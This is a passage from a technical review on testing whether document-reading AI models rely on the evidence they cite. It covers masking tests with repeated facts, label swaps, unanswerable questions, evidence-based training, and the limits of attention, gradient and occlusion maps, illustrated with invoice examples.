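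Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, are small vision-language models whose weights anyone can download. The third was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text of the pages, with a marker in place of each hidden line. The percentages below are the shares of initially correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Correct answers, facts with copies | Marked evidence hidden | Every known place hidden | Controls, marked evidence hidden |
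|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

When a fact had a copy, most answers survived the first mask. Between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model, survived the first mask but not the second. A test with a single mask would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. For Qwen2.5-VL, 16 of 29 answers followed this pattern. Yuan and colleagues read all 16 and found that each answer after the second mask was wrong, not just differently worded. One, for example, changed from 92 to 72.

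The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 75 percent. Still, the lower end of the interval is above 22 percent for every model, while random masks changed only 4 to 10 percent of answers. The facts were not a random sample, and a copy was always among the six pages, so these figures don't show how often single masks mislead in general. But retrieving a copy along with the evidence is fairly common. For half of the benchmark questions with a copy on another page, the first five results of a keyword search included both.

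The models had instructions to reply "Not answerable" if the document didn't contain the answer. Qwen2.5-VL did so for only 5 of the 98 controls when a box covered the evidence. Like the two invented models, it nearly always gave some answer, so a confident reply doesn't show that the evidence was visible.

The controls also served as a check on the masks. If a fact is in only one place, hiding that place should usually make the answer wrong. Before the experiment, Yuan and colleagues decided to trust the masks for a given model only if at most 20 percent of its control answers stayed correct, excluding those it could give without the document. Qwen2.5-VL passed with 14.0 percent and Qwen3-4B with 11.6. InternVL3 failed with 20.4 percent and GPT-6.1 with 28.4.

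Yuan and colleagues then read the surviving answers, 11 from InternVL3 and 19 from GPT-6.1. For 8 of the InternVL3 answers and 14 of the GPT-6.1 answers, the fact was still in the input because another page restated it, a picture showed it, or the model could count or infer it from what remained. The other three from InternVL3 were guesses among a few options, and the other five from GPT-6.1 apparently came from a published document it had memorized. Excluding the cases where the fact was still available lowers the rates to 6.5 percent for InternVL3 and 9.4 percent for GPT-6.1, but the researchers made this correction after seeing the results.

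By their own rule, the masks are therefore not validated for two of the four models. Incomplete masking lowers the 41 to 56 percent, because an answer that survives only because the fact is still visible somewhere will survive both masks. The failure matters more for anyone testing a single answer, since an answer that survives every mask may come from memory or from a logo left uncovered.

### How copies split the credit

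Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite, which hides many combinations of regions rather than one region at a time. It divides a text into parts, usually sentences, and keeps or removes each at random. For each combination, it records the probability *p* of the model's original answer and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which parts are present, and each part's weight is its importance score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random combinations were enough.

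Hiding parts of the page at random helps with repeated values, but only partly. Suppose an invoice prints 1,440 twice and a model answers 1,440 whenever at least one copy is visible. If each copy is kept independently with a probability of one half, the model gives this answer every time the upper copy is visible and half the time when it is hidden. The difference is 0.5, so a simple linear model of the answer's probability gives each copy a weight of 0.5. A value printed only once would get a weight of 1, and each of three copies would get 0.25. Removing one copy at a time would give every copy of a repeated value a weight of zero.

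Yuan and colleagues found much the same when they ran ContextCite on their six-page inputs with Qwen3-4B, using 128 random combinations. The text block with the marked evidence had a mean score of 32.8 for controls but 10.1 when there was a copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The scores of all the places that stated the fact added up to 30.6, so the total credit was about the same but was split among them. A heatmap of these scores would look faint over the evidence that the answer depends on. The scores were also noisy. Block scores from 64 and 128 combinations had a correlation of only 0.46, so the averages are more reliable than the map of any single document.

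### Finding the copies automatically

To test whether an answer depends on a fact, one has to know every place that states it, and ordinary datasets don't list them. Yuan and colleagues built a procedure to find them, using Qwen2.5-VL:

1. The model looks at the region under test and writes down the fact it provides, along with the key numbers or phrases.
2. A text search collects other blocks of text that might state the same fact.
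3. The model looks at each of these blocks separately and decides whether it states the fact by itself.
4. A mask covers the original region and every block that the model accepted.

With these automatic masks, survival fell from 76–86 percent to 32–38 percent for the two small vision-language models and the text model. Masking every block the annotators knew about lowered it to 20–24 percent. For each of the three models, the automatic masks closed about 78 percent of the gap in survival between hiding one region and hiding all the known ones. Hiding the same amount of unrelated text made almost no difference. GPT-6.1's survival rate fell less, from 94 to 69 percent.

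The search for copies did worse over whole documents than in the masking experiment, because only copies among the six pages mattered in the experiment. Over whole documents, it found 55 percent of the pages with copies, short of the 70 percent target, even after a reviewer credited it with ten real copies that the annotators had missed. It looks only for text, so it can't find a number that appears only in a chart or a logo.

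A cruder rule hides every block that contains one of the key numbers or phrases. This lowered survival further, to between 8 and 21 percent, but it hid three times as much of the page. Only 27 percent of the extra blocks were copies, compared with 61 percent for the automatic procedure. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5 percent of the controls, compared with 3.3 percent. On an invoice where the tax is 240 and one of the items also costs 240, this rule would hide the item's price in a test about the tax, and the answer might then change for reasons unrelated to the tax field.

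Yuan and colleagues note that the benchmark DocAttriBench and the abstention method EVICT both still mask one region at a time.

### Masked pages are unlike training pages

A more general objection is that a model has rarely seen pages with boxes over them, so its answer may change because the page looks strange and not because the evidence is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a set of photographs with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But a new classifier trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information needed was still there and the first classifier couldn't use it.

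Later work gives more detailed examples of the errors that masking can cause. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of photographs, and a standard convolutional network began to classify them as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They also measured the problem in a language model after replacing words with a meaningless string.

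These experiments mostly hid a large part of the input. Covering one value on an invoice changes much less of it. The small effect of random masks on Yuan and colleagues' document models suggests that this also disturbs the model much less. The objection is more serious for tests that hide nearly everything except a small region.

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains a new model from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. Masked images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new model was trained on them. However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, this tests a different model. If we covered the total on every training invoice, the new model might learn to add the subtotal and the tax. This would show that the total can be recovered from the rest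 of the page, but not whether the original model read the printed total. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of copies either, since accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone.

ROAR scores themselves can also be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred explanation maps before the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They trace this to the shape of the masks, because a blurred map removes compact blocks instead of scattered pixels. On bird photographs, erasing a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 71 percent accuracy, while erasing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent.

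Random control masks should therefore match the real mask in shape as well as area. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), a study of how models read text in images, compared the effect of removing the text with that of random boxes that matched the text boxes in number, area and proportions. The random boxes had almost no effect on the measure of text reading.

Even a well-matched random mask can't rule out every side effect of masking a document. A grey box after "Total" looks like a deliberate redaction, while the same box over part of an address may look like a stain. A model might react to the redaction itself, especially after training with Pinto and colleagues' countermeasure. Covering the value next to "Tax" while asking for the total would be a better control than covering a random line.

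Another approach is to remove part of the image without replacing it. Vision transformers allow this because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. In Jain and colleagues' tests, such a model usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the image removed. However, the patches must be removed before the encoder runs. *Seeing without Looking* points out that if they are removed later, the encoder may already have mixed information between patches, leaving some of a deleted patch's content in its neighbours.

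Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output rather than its input. They fit a small linear layer that adjusts the model's scores on masked inputs to match its predictions on the intact ones. This often worked at least as well as retraining, but it was designed for classifiers with a few possible answers. With *m* answers the layer has *m*² + *m* parameters, which comes to 2.5 billion for a text decoder with 50,000 tokens. They suggest a much smaller version for such cases. Using this method for a removal test is also risky, because it trains the model to give the original answer even when the evidence for it is gone.

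The last option is a fill that looks natural. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative model to replace the hidden part of a photograph with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built the same idea into three existing explanation methods and reported more accurate maps. The choice of fill doesn't always matter much. *Where Vision Becomes Text* compared two generative fills with a blur and got similar results. *When Evidence Vanishes* trained a medical model with one kind of fill and tested it with another. Hiding the relevant area still had a clear effect, while hiding a random area had very little.

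A generative fill can defeat the purpose of the test on a document. Given a subtotal of 1,200 and a tax of 240, a good generative model might well write the correct total, 1,440, in the gap. A weaker one might write 1,450, and the test would then measure how the tested model reads a false total. Blank paper is safer because it contains no number, and an invoice with an empty space after "Total" is unusual but plausible.

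## Changing the label or asking for a field that is not there

Hiding 1,440 had the same effect on the label reader as on the largest-amount model. A label test leaves the values visible and deletes, swaps or renames the words next to them. Editing a value or asking for a field that isn't on the page serves the same purpose. These changes should affect a grounded answer in a predictable way.

### The tests on the invoice

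The table shows how each change affects the two invented models. The question is "What is the total?" except in the last row.

| Change | Label reader | Largest-amount model | What else could explain a real model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 (0.96) | 1,440 (0.96) | |
| Delete "Total" | Any amount (0.33 each) | 1,440 (0.96) | It may keep 1,440 because of its position, because 1,200 + 240 = 1,440, or because a copy still has its label |
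| Swap "Total" and "Subtotal" | 1,200 (0.96) | 1,440 (0.96) | It may keep 1,440 because the new labels contradict the sum |
| Rename "Total" to "Amount due" | 1,440 (0.96) if it knows the phrase, otherwise any amount | 1,440 (0.96) | It may change its answer because the wording is unfamiliar |
| Print 940 instead of 1,440 | 940 (0.96) | 1,200 (0.96) | It may answer 1,440 from memory or by addition |
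| Ask for the discount | Any amount (0.33 each) | 1,440 (0.96) | It may name an amount because its training or prompt always demands an answer |

With "Total" deleted, the label reader has no match and can only guess. One guess in three will still be 1,440, so a single invoice isn't enough for this test. Swapping labels is more informative because the label reader should then give a particular new answer.

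Editing the value makes the two models give different answers only if it changes which amount is the largest. Both return 1,540 if the page prints 1,540 instead of 1,440, but their answers differ if it prints 940.

Real models may use several cues at once. In the combined model from the training example, an amount scores *a* for being the largest and *b* for having the right label. Let *D* be the logarithm of the probability of 1,440 divided by that of 1,200. Swapping "Total" and "Subtotal" then gives

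$$D_{\text{before}} = a + b, \qquad D_{\text{after}} = a - b.$$

Half the difference between the two values of *D* is *b*, and half their sum is *a*. With *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.4, *D* falls from 4.0 to 3.2 after the swap. The model still answers 1,440, with a probability of 0.94, so someone who recorded only the answers would miss the label's small effect. The cues in a real network won't add up like this, but a change in *D* still shows that the label had some influence.

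### When a careful reader would keep the answer

If someone erased the word "Total" from the invoice, most people would still say that the total is 1,440, because that number is on the last line and equals the subtotal plus the tax. A model that still answers 1,440 may have made the same inference, so its answer doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. If the total is repeated elsewhere on the page, the test must remove the label there too.

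The swap has a similar weakness. It produces an invoice with a total of 1,200, a tax of 240 and a subtotal of 1,440, and a careful reader might conclude that someone had mixed up the labels. This can be avoided by also changing "Tax" to "Discount":

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Total | 1,200 |
| Discount | 240 |
| Subtotal | 1,440 |

The numbers are in the same places, and the arithmetic is right again, since 1,440 − 240 = 1,200. A model that uses the labels should now answer 1,200. One that still answers 1,440 is probably relying on size or position. We can distinguish these by putting the lines in their usual order, with the total at the bottom. A model that takes the last amount then answers 1,200, while one that takes the largest still answers 1,440.

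Swaps are also easier to interpret if no arithmetic connects the fields, as with an order number and a customer number. The edit needs a control. Erasing "Total" and reprinting it in the same typeface shows whether the model reacts to traces of the editing.

### Experiments on forms and invoices

Few published experiments seem to change the labels on forms or invoices to test a model. The most detailed is by Xue, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Transformer-based Form Field Extractors via Form Attacks*. They tested LayoutLM, a model that receives transcribed words and their positions, on 338 real invoices from suppliers not in its training data. The model assigns words to seven fixed fields, including the total, the tax and the invoice number, rather than answering questions. Xue and colleagues edited the transcribed text and its coordinates, not the page image.

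| Change | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0 |
| Delete the labels of the seven fields | 59.1 |
| Delete all the words around each value | 61.3 |
| Delete about as many words at random | 67.7 |
| Replace a tenth of the other words with synonyms | 69.5 |
| Move labels and values together to new places | 58.8 |
| Replace values with random ones of the same type | 54.5 |

Deleting the labels lowered the F1 score by 10.9 points, much more than deleting a larger number of random words did, so the labels clearly mattered. But the model kept most of its score. One possible reason is that an invoice may contain only one date, which a model can find without a label. The F1 scores average over all seven fields, so they don't show how often the model still found the total.

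Replacing the values hurt LayoutLM's performance even more than deleting the labels did. A model that relied on labels should have coped with a new invoice number, so LayoutLM had apparently learned what the values usually look like. Some of the replacements may have looked odd, since the random numbers had between 3 and 12 digits. Xue and colleagues left the total and the amount due unchanged because they are arithmetically tied to other amounts, so this part of the experiment doesn't test the largest-amount rule.

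Moving a label together with its value lowered LayoutLM's F1 by 11.2 points, but lowered text-only BERT's by only 3.4. A model that depends on the link between label and value should be unaffected, so this suggests that LayoutLM relied partly on where fields usually appear. The effect was greater on receipts, where the company name and address are always at the top. When Xue and colleagues moved them to the bottom, F1 fell to 21.6 for the company and 1.7 for the address. Because these fields have no labels to change, only moving the value can reveal the shortcut.

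Synonyms had almost no effect, but only one word in ten changed, so most labels kept their original wording. *Value Retrieval with Arbitrary Queries for Form-like Documents* (2021) varied the wording of the query instead. On real invoices, a baseline model trained on scanned forms had an F1 of 32.5 when the query repeated the label as printed, and 5.7 when the query used the general name of the field. A model like this may depend on labels and still fail when "Total" becomes "Amount due", because it matches words rather than their meaning.

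Xie, Wendt and colleagues (2022), in *An Augmentation Strategy for Visually Rich Documents*, changed labels to create training data. Their method, FieldSwap, can change the label of an amount on a payslip from "Base Salary" to "Overtime" and add the result as a new example of overtime pay. With 10 to 250 training documents, FieldSwap raised average F1 by 1 to 7 points on six of seven datasets.

Xie and colleagues' model couldn't have learned the largest-amount rule, because it received each amount's position and the words around it, but not the amount itself. They chose this design partly because label swaps are awkward for models that read the values. The tax and the total differ in size, and swapping their labels produces examples that break this pattern. Such examples are a nuisance in training, but a test for the largest-amount rule needs them. Payslips pose another problem. "Base Salary"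 may label both this month's pay and the pay for the year so far, so changing the label can alter two fields at once.

### Questions with no answer

Asking for a field that isn't on the page requires no editing. Neither invented model can decline to answer, so suppose we give both an extra option, "not stated", with a fixed score of 2. When we ask for the discount, the label reader chooses "not stated" with a probability of 0.71. The largest-amount model chooses it with a probability of only 0.12 and otherwise mostly answers 1,440.

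If we raise the score of "not stated" to 5, both models usually decline to answer, but they also decline when asked for the total. A high abstention rate on absent fields is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate on present fields. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, counts a value for an empty field as a hallucination and a missing value for a filled field as an omission.

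Models are known to invent values in this kind of work. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) describes multimodal models that return an address found nowhere on the page, and links such errors to missing or incomplete fields. It also describes an error closer to the shortcuts discussed here, in which the model finds a relevant value but assigns it to the wrong field.

An absent-field question also has to be too difficult to solve by matching words. A model could search the page for "discount" and decline to answer if the word isn't there. This works on the example invoice but fails on one that prints a discount code without a discount amount. In *TUBench* (2024), models easily recognised that a question was unanswerable when it was paired with a random, unrelated photograph. They did worse on the original questions, which people had written to be unanswerable for a particular image.

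A model's expectations can override visible evidence that something is missing. The ten models in *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tended to report that a familiar object still had a part that had been edited out of the picture. In one case, a model cropped the image to check an aircraft's tail. The crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model attributed this to the cropping. These were pictures of objects, not documents, but a model might make a similar mistake with an invoice that has no total, because nearly every invoice has one.

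Two established document benchmarks, DUDE and MMLongBench-Doc, include unanswerable questions. DUDE has more than 40,000 questions on about 5,000 documents. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of MMLongBench-Doc, 208 of the 1,071 questions have no answer in the document, so a model that always declined would score 19.4 percent. The corrections also show that it is hard to be sure an answer is absent. The original benchmark contained the same question twice, once with the answer "46%" and once with "Not answerable", although the figure was on page 97.

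A more thorough search may help models too. *InSight-doc* (2026) presents a system that collects evidence over several rounds and can examine individual regions of a page. In one setting, the system improved F1 on the unanswerable questions in DUDE and MMLongBench-Doc by 15.0 and 19.2 points. These gains don't show how often the system declined to answer answerable questions.

In *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026) started with 300 questions from DUDE and 300 from MPDocVQA, a multi-page relative of DocVQA. They made the questions harder by replacing one to three details in each with others of the same type from the same document. For example, a question about 2009 might become one about 2011. A language model then smoothed the wording.

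This produced 2,176 candidate questions, many of which might still have had an answer by accident. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each one against every page, and 593 remained. Human reviewers found its verdicts about 97 percent precise, so a few of the remaining questions are probably answerable.

Twelve models then received each question with one page at a time, and the only correct response was "No answer". Napolitano and colleagues measured how often a model declined on individual pages, and how often it declined on every page of a document:

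| | DUDE | MPDocVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, average over pages | 83.5% | 88.1% |
| Best model, every page | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| OpenAI's o3, average over pages | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| OpenAI's o3, every page | 23.9% | 16.3% |
| Weakest model, every page | 7.0% | 3.7% |

The stricter measure penalises long documents. A model that wrongly answers on one page in ten, independently of the others, would decline on all seven pages of a seven-page document only 48 percent of the time. Requiring it to decline on every page still makes sense, because one false answer is enough to mislead a user.

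Qwen and Gemma models did best, and larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Questions were hardest when the substituted detail appeared on the page the model was given, as on an invoice with several dates or amounts. The models handled changed numbers and places fairly well but did poorly with structural changes, such as "Table" in place of "Figure".

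Telling the models that a question might have no answer improved their results considerably, as did adding the OCR text, so some of the failures came from always giving an answer or from misreading the document. The benchmark also marks every response except "No answer" as wrong, without distinguishing between them. Identifying a shortcut would require checking whether the model gave the answer to the original question, which would suggest that it had ignored the changed detail.

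### Training models to depend on the evidence

Some methods check an answer against the region that the model cites and withhold it if the check fails. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, instead trained a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. They used about 100,000 images, including photographs, science diagrams, charts, tables and documents. An automatic procedure picks out key phrases in the question and uses an object detector and OCR to find matching regions in the image. Each image then appears in three versions:

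| Version | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The correct answer | "Unknown" |
| Irrelevant regions hidden | The correct answer | "Unknown" |
| Evidence hidden | "Unknown" | Any other answer, especially the correct one |

The second version prevents the model from answering "Unknown" whenever there is a mask. Training also rewards the model for using the required output format and drawing boxes around the right regions. The model generates four responses to each question, and the updates favour those with above-average rewards.

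Xu and colleagues tested the result on photographs, text in natural scenes, diagrams, charts and documents. Accuracy improved on all six general benchmarks, but the document results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 63.7 percent on the form dataset DeepForm and fell from 92.0 to 86.8 percent on DocVQA. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning reduced DocVQA accuracy to 51.9 percent and adding the images with hidden regions raised it to 84.3 percent, so the extra images mainly recovered accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

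Xu and colleagues write in their plain-language summary of *DeFacto* that the model is less likely to guess when key evidence is missing. Their main results cover accuracy and the overlap between the model's boxes and human ones, but not how often the model answered "Unknown" when it should have.

Like Pinto and colleagues' training on covered answers, this method doesn't prevent the model from using the largest-amount rule. The model could answer "Unknown" only when a mask covers the total's usual place, so images with irrelevant regions hidden wouldn't expose the shortcut.

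The opposite problem occurs when a model reads an uncovered copy of the total, or adds 1,200 and 240 to get it, and receives the heaviest penalty even though its answer is well supported.

In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) black out the parts of an image that most affect the correct response, collect the model's mistakes, and train it not to make them on the intact image. Their method is for general visual reasoning. It would do little about the largest-amount rule, because a model following that rule answers 1,200 when 1,440 is hidden, a mistake it almost never makes on the intact invoice.

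*Evidence-RL* (2026) rewards correct answers that depend on a particular region. For each response, the training procedure runs a graded removal test on that region and on several others of equal area, replacing the model's internal representation of each with an average of its surroundings. If *s* is the fall in log-probability for the evidence region, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the other falls, the evidence margin is

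$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right),$$

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With *R* as the score for correctness, the reward is

$$R \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m.$$

A correct answer earns about 1.1 if it depends strongly on the evidence region (*m* close to 1), but 0.5 if that region matters no more than the others (*m* = 0). A wrong answer earns at most 0.1.

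The evidence regions in the experiments were boxes around objects in photographs. The nine test benchmarks covered tasks such as counting, spatial reasoning, mathematics and science, but not document question answering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose from 61.19 to 67.13, compared with 63.99 for the best rival training method.

On the invoice, the scores would depend on the choice of region. If the region contains only the value 1,440, both invented models depend on it completely, and both receive 1.1. If it contains only the word "Total" and the comparison regions contain the other labels, the label reader still receives 1.1, but the largest-amount model receives 0.5. Even with this second choice, training might not remove the shortcut. It compares responses from the same model, so it could favour label reading only if some of those responses already depended on the label more than others.

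## What attention, gradient and occlusion maps show when the model takes a shortcut

A label test distinguishes the two invented models, but someone has to edit the page to run it. An explanation map is easier to get because software can draw one for any page and answer. Whether the map also distinguishes the models depends on how the software turns a model's calculations into a score for each region.

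Long answers make these maps harder to interpret. An image classifier has a single output to explain, but a document model writes "1,440" as several tokens. The software makes a map for each token and usually adds the maps together. Suppose a model writes one character at a time and has to choose between a total of 1,440, a subtotal of 1,200 and a tax of 240. Writing "1" rules out the tax, and writing "4" as the third character rules out the subtotal. The comma would follow the "1" in either remaining amount, and the last two characters only finish copying the total. Three of the five maps therefore concern copying rather than the choice, but the sum weights all five equally. Real models split numbers in different ways, but a long answer usually contains many tokens that follow almost automatically from the first few.

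### Attention weights

Each time the decoder of Pix2Struct or Donut writes a token, it takes a weighted average of vectors that represent the image patches. The attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. If *q*ₜ is the decoder's query vector for token *t*, *k*ⱼ the key vector of patch *j*, and *d* the length of these vectors, one attention head gives patch *j* the weight

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}.$$

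A layer has several heads. A simple map averages the weights of all *H* heads in the last layer over the *m* tokens of the answer:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{mH} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{t,j}.$$

Souibgui and colleagues took their raw attention maps from Pix2Struct's last layer.

A map of the decoder's attention highlights the value however the model chose it, and may leave the label dark even if the model used it. The encoder exchanges information between patches before the decoder starts, so the vector for "1,440" may already include the fact that "Total" is next to it. If so, the decoder does not need to attend to the label.

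This mixing makes raw attention a poor guide to what matters in the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

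They proposed attention rollout to trace the exchanges back to the input. Let *Ā*⁽ˡ⁾ be the attention weights of layer *l*, averaged over its heads. Each layer also passes its vectors on unchanged and adds the result of attention to them, so rollout gives half the weight to the identity matrix *I*. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

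The entry *R*ᵢⱼ estimates how much of input patch *j* is in the final vector at position *i*. In an encoder-decoder model, one can multiply the decoder's attention to each position *i* by *R*ᵢⱼ and sum over *i*.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much less clear in a pretrained sentiment model, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients and found no correlation above 0.14 for raw attention or rollout.

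Rollout can also make a shortcut look like label reading. Suppose the encoder has one layer, in which the patch with 1,440 gives 0.8 of its attention to "Total" and 0.2 to itself, and the decoder attends only to 1,440. The last-layer map puts all its weight on the value, while rollout gives the value 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the label 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the encoder may attend to "Total" because it learned in pretraining to relate neighbouring words in any document. The decoder could ignore the label information in the value's vector and choose the amount by its size, and the rollout map would be the same.

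Recent papers that use rollout are cautious about this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for the exact path information takes through the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout in an image classifier estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class has the highest score. So for the invoice, rollout isn't designed to explain why the model preferred 1,440 to 1,200.

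Many general vision-language models process image patches and words as one sequence in a decoder, where each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would then favour the beginning of the input unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a generative model: large false highlights on the last two image patches, perhaps also caused by the restriction on attention. If the patches run from the top left to the bottom right, the last two are in the corner where the total appears on many invoices. A highlight there could therefore look like an excellent explanation even if it had nothing to do with the answer.

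### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if the input changed very slightly. Grad-CAM applies this idea to the features inside a network. Let *f*ⱼₖ be feature *k* of patch *j* in some layer, *N* the number of patches, and *z*ₜ the score of answer token *t* before the softmax. Grad-CAM first finds the average effect of each feature on that score, then adds up the features of each patch with these averages as weights:

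$$\alpha_{t,k} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial f_{jk}}, \qquad G_{t,j} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_{t,k} f_{jk}\Big), \qquad M_j = \sum_{t=1}^{m} G_{t,j}.$$

The last step adds together the maps for all the answer's tokens. Souibgui and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to Pix2Struct in this way, and suspect that combining the tokens is one reason the resulting maps did poorly in their comparison.

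Unlike rollout, Grad-CAM depends on the token it explains, so one could apply it only to the third character of the answer and replace *z*ₜ with the score of "4" minus the score of "2". This would remove much of what the two amounts have in common and focus the map on the choice between them. But averaging over patches loses where on the page a feature had its effect, and taking the maximum with zero deletes any region that counts against the answer. A feature that responds to large numbers could make 1,440 bright even if the label played no part.

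Gradients also become small when a model is confident. Suppose the label reader gives 1,440 a score of 4*u*, where *u* is 1 if the word "Total" is fully visible and 0 if it is gone. The probability of 1,440 is then

$$p(u) = \frac{e^{4u}}{e^{4u} + 2}.$$

At *u* = 1, the gradient is 4*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.14. Deleting the label lowers the probability by 0.63, from 0.96 to 0.33, so the gradient understates the label's importance by a factor of more than four.

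Integrated gradients is a method that addresses this problem. It averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline, such as a page without the label, and the actual page:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\big(b + v(x - b)\big)\, dv.$$

Here *x* is the input, *b* is the baseline, and *v* is the fraction of the way from *b* to *x*. For the label in this example, the integral is *p*(1) − *p*(0), which is exactly 0.63. For the largest-amount model, it is 0. The method works well here because the baseline differs from the page only in the label. With a real document, the researcher has to choose what an absent label looks like, and the map depends on that choice.

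### Hiding parts of the page

Occlusion is the removal test applied to one region after another, with the results drawn as a map. The score of region *R* is the fall in the probability of the original answer:

$$O(R) = p(y \mid x, q) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus R}, q).$$

Like ContextCite, RISE and LIME hide many random combinations of regions. RISE scores a region by the average probability of the original answer across the masked pages where that region is visible. LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to masked pages that resemble the original.

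The table shows occlusion and RISE scores for the invoice. Each of the six words and numbers is a separate region, and RISE keeps each region visible with probability one half.

| Region | Occlusion, label reader | Occlusion, largest-amount model | RISE, label reader | RISE, largest-amount model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| "Total" | 0.63 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| "Subtotal" or "Tax" | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
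| 1,200 or 240 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The brightest region in both occlusion maps is 1,440, with the same score. The two models' maps differ only in the region containing the word "Total". Someone who checks whether the brightest region is on the right answer would approve both maps.

The size of the hidden regions also matters. If the software hides whole lines, "Total" and "1,440" disappear together, and the line scores 0.96 for both models, so the scores no longer distinguish them. Square patches on a real page can have the same effect if a short label is close to its value.

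The RISE scores are more surprising because "Total" has the same score for both models. For the label reader, the important difference is that the other labels score 0.1 lower, at 0.39, which would be hard to see on a colour scale from 0 to 1. LIME avoids the problem by comparing pages with and without each region. Unweighted LIME gives "Total" a score of 0.20 for the label reader and 0 for the largest-amount model.

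Souibgui and colleagues consider methods of this kind often more reliable than gradients, but computationally demanding because they need so many masked pages. *AtMan* estimates that LIME and a related method, SHAP, would need several hundred thousand runs of a large language model, which would make them impractical. Dividing the page into larger regions means fewer masked pages, but makes it more likely that a label and its value end up in the same region.

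### A map from a different model

Some maps used to explain an answer come from a model that had no part in producing it. ColPali is a retrieval model that finds pages relevant to a question. It turns each question token into a vector *u*ᵢ and each image patch into a vector *v*ⱼ, then scores the page by taking the best match for each token:

$$S = \sum_i \max_j \, (u_i \cdot v_j).$$

A heatmap can show the individual similarities *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ for one word or for the whole question. Souibgui and colleagues gave ColPali the question together with the answer and used the heatmap as a possible explanation for Pix2Struct.

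ColPali doesn't use Pix2Struct's weights, gradients or probabilities to calculate its map. If the question is "What is the total?" and the answer is "1,440", ColPali produces the same map for a model that reads the label and a model that picks the largest amount. A good retrieval model would probably highlight both the word "Total" and the number, so the map would suggest that the largest-amount model had read the label.

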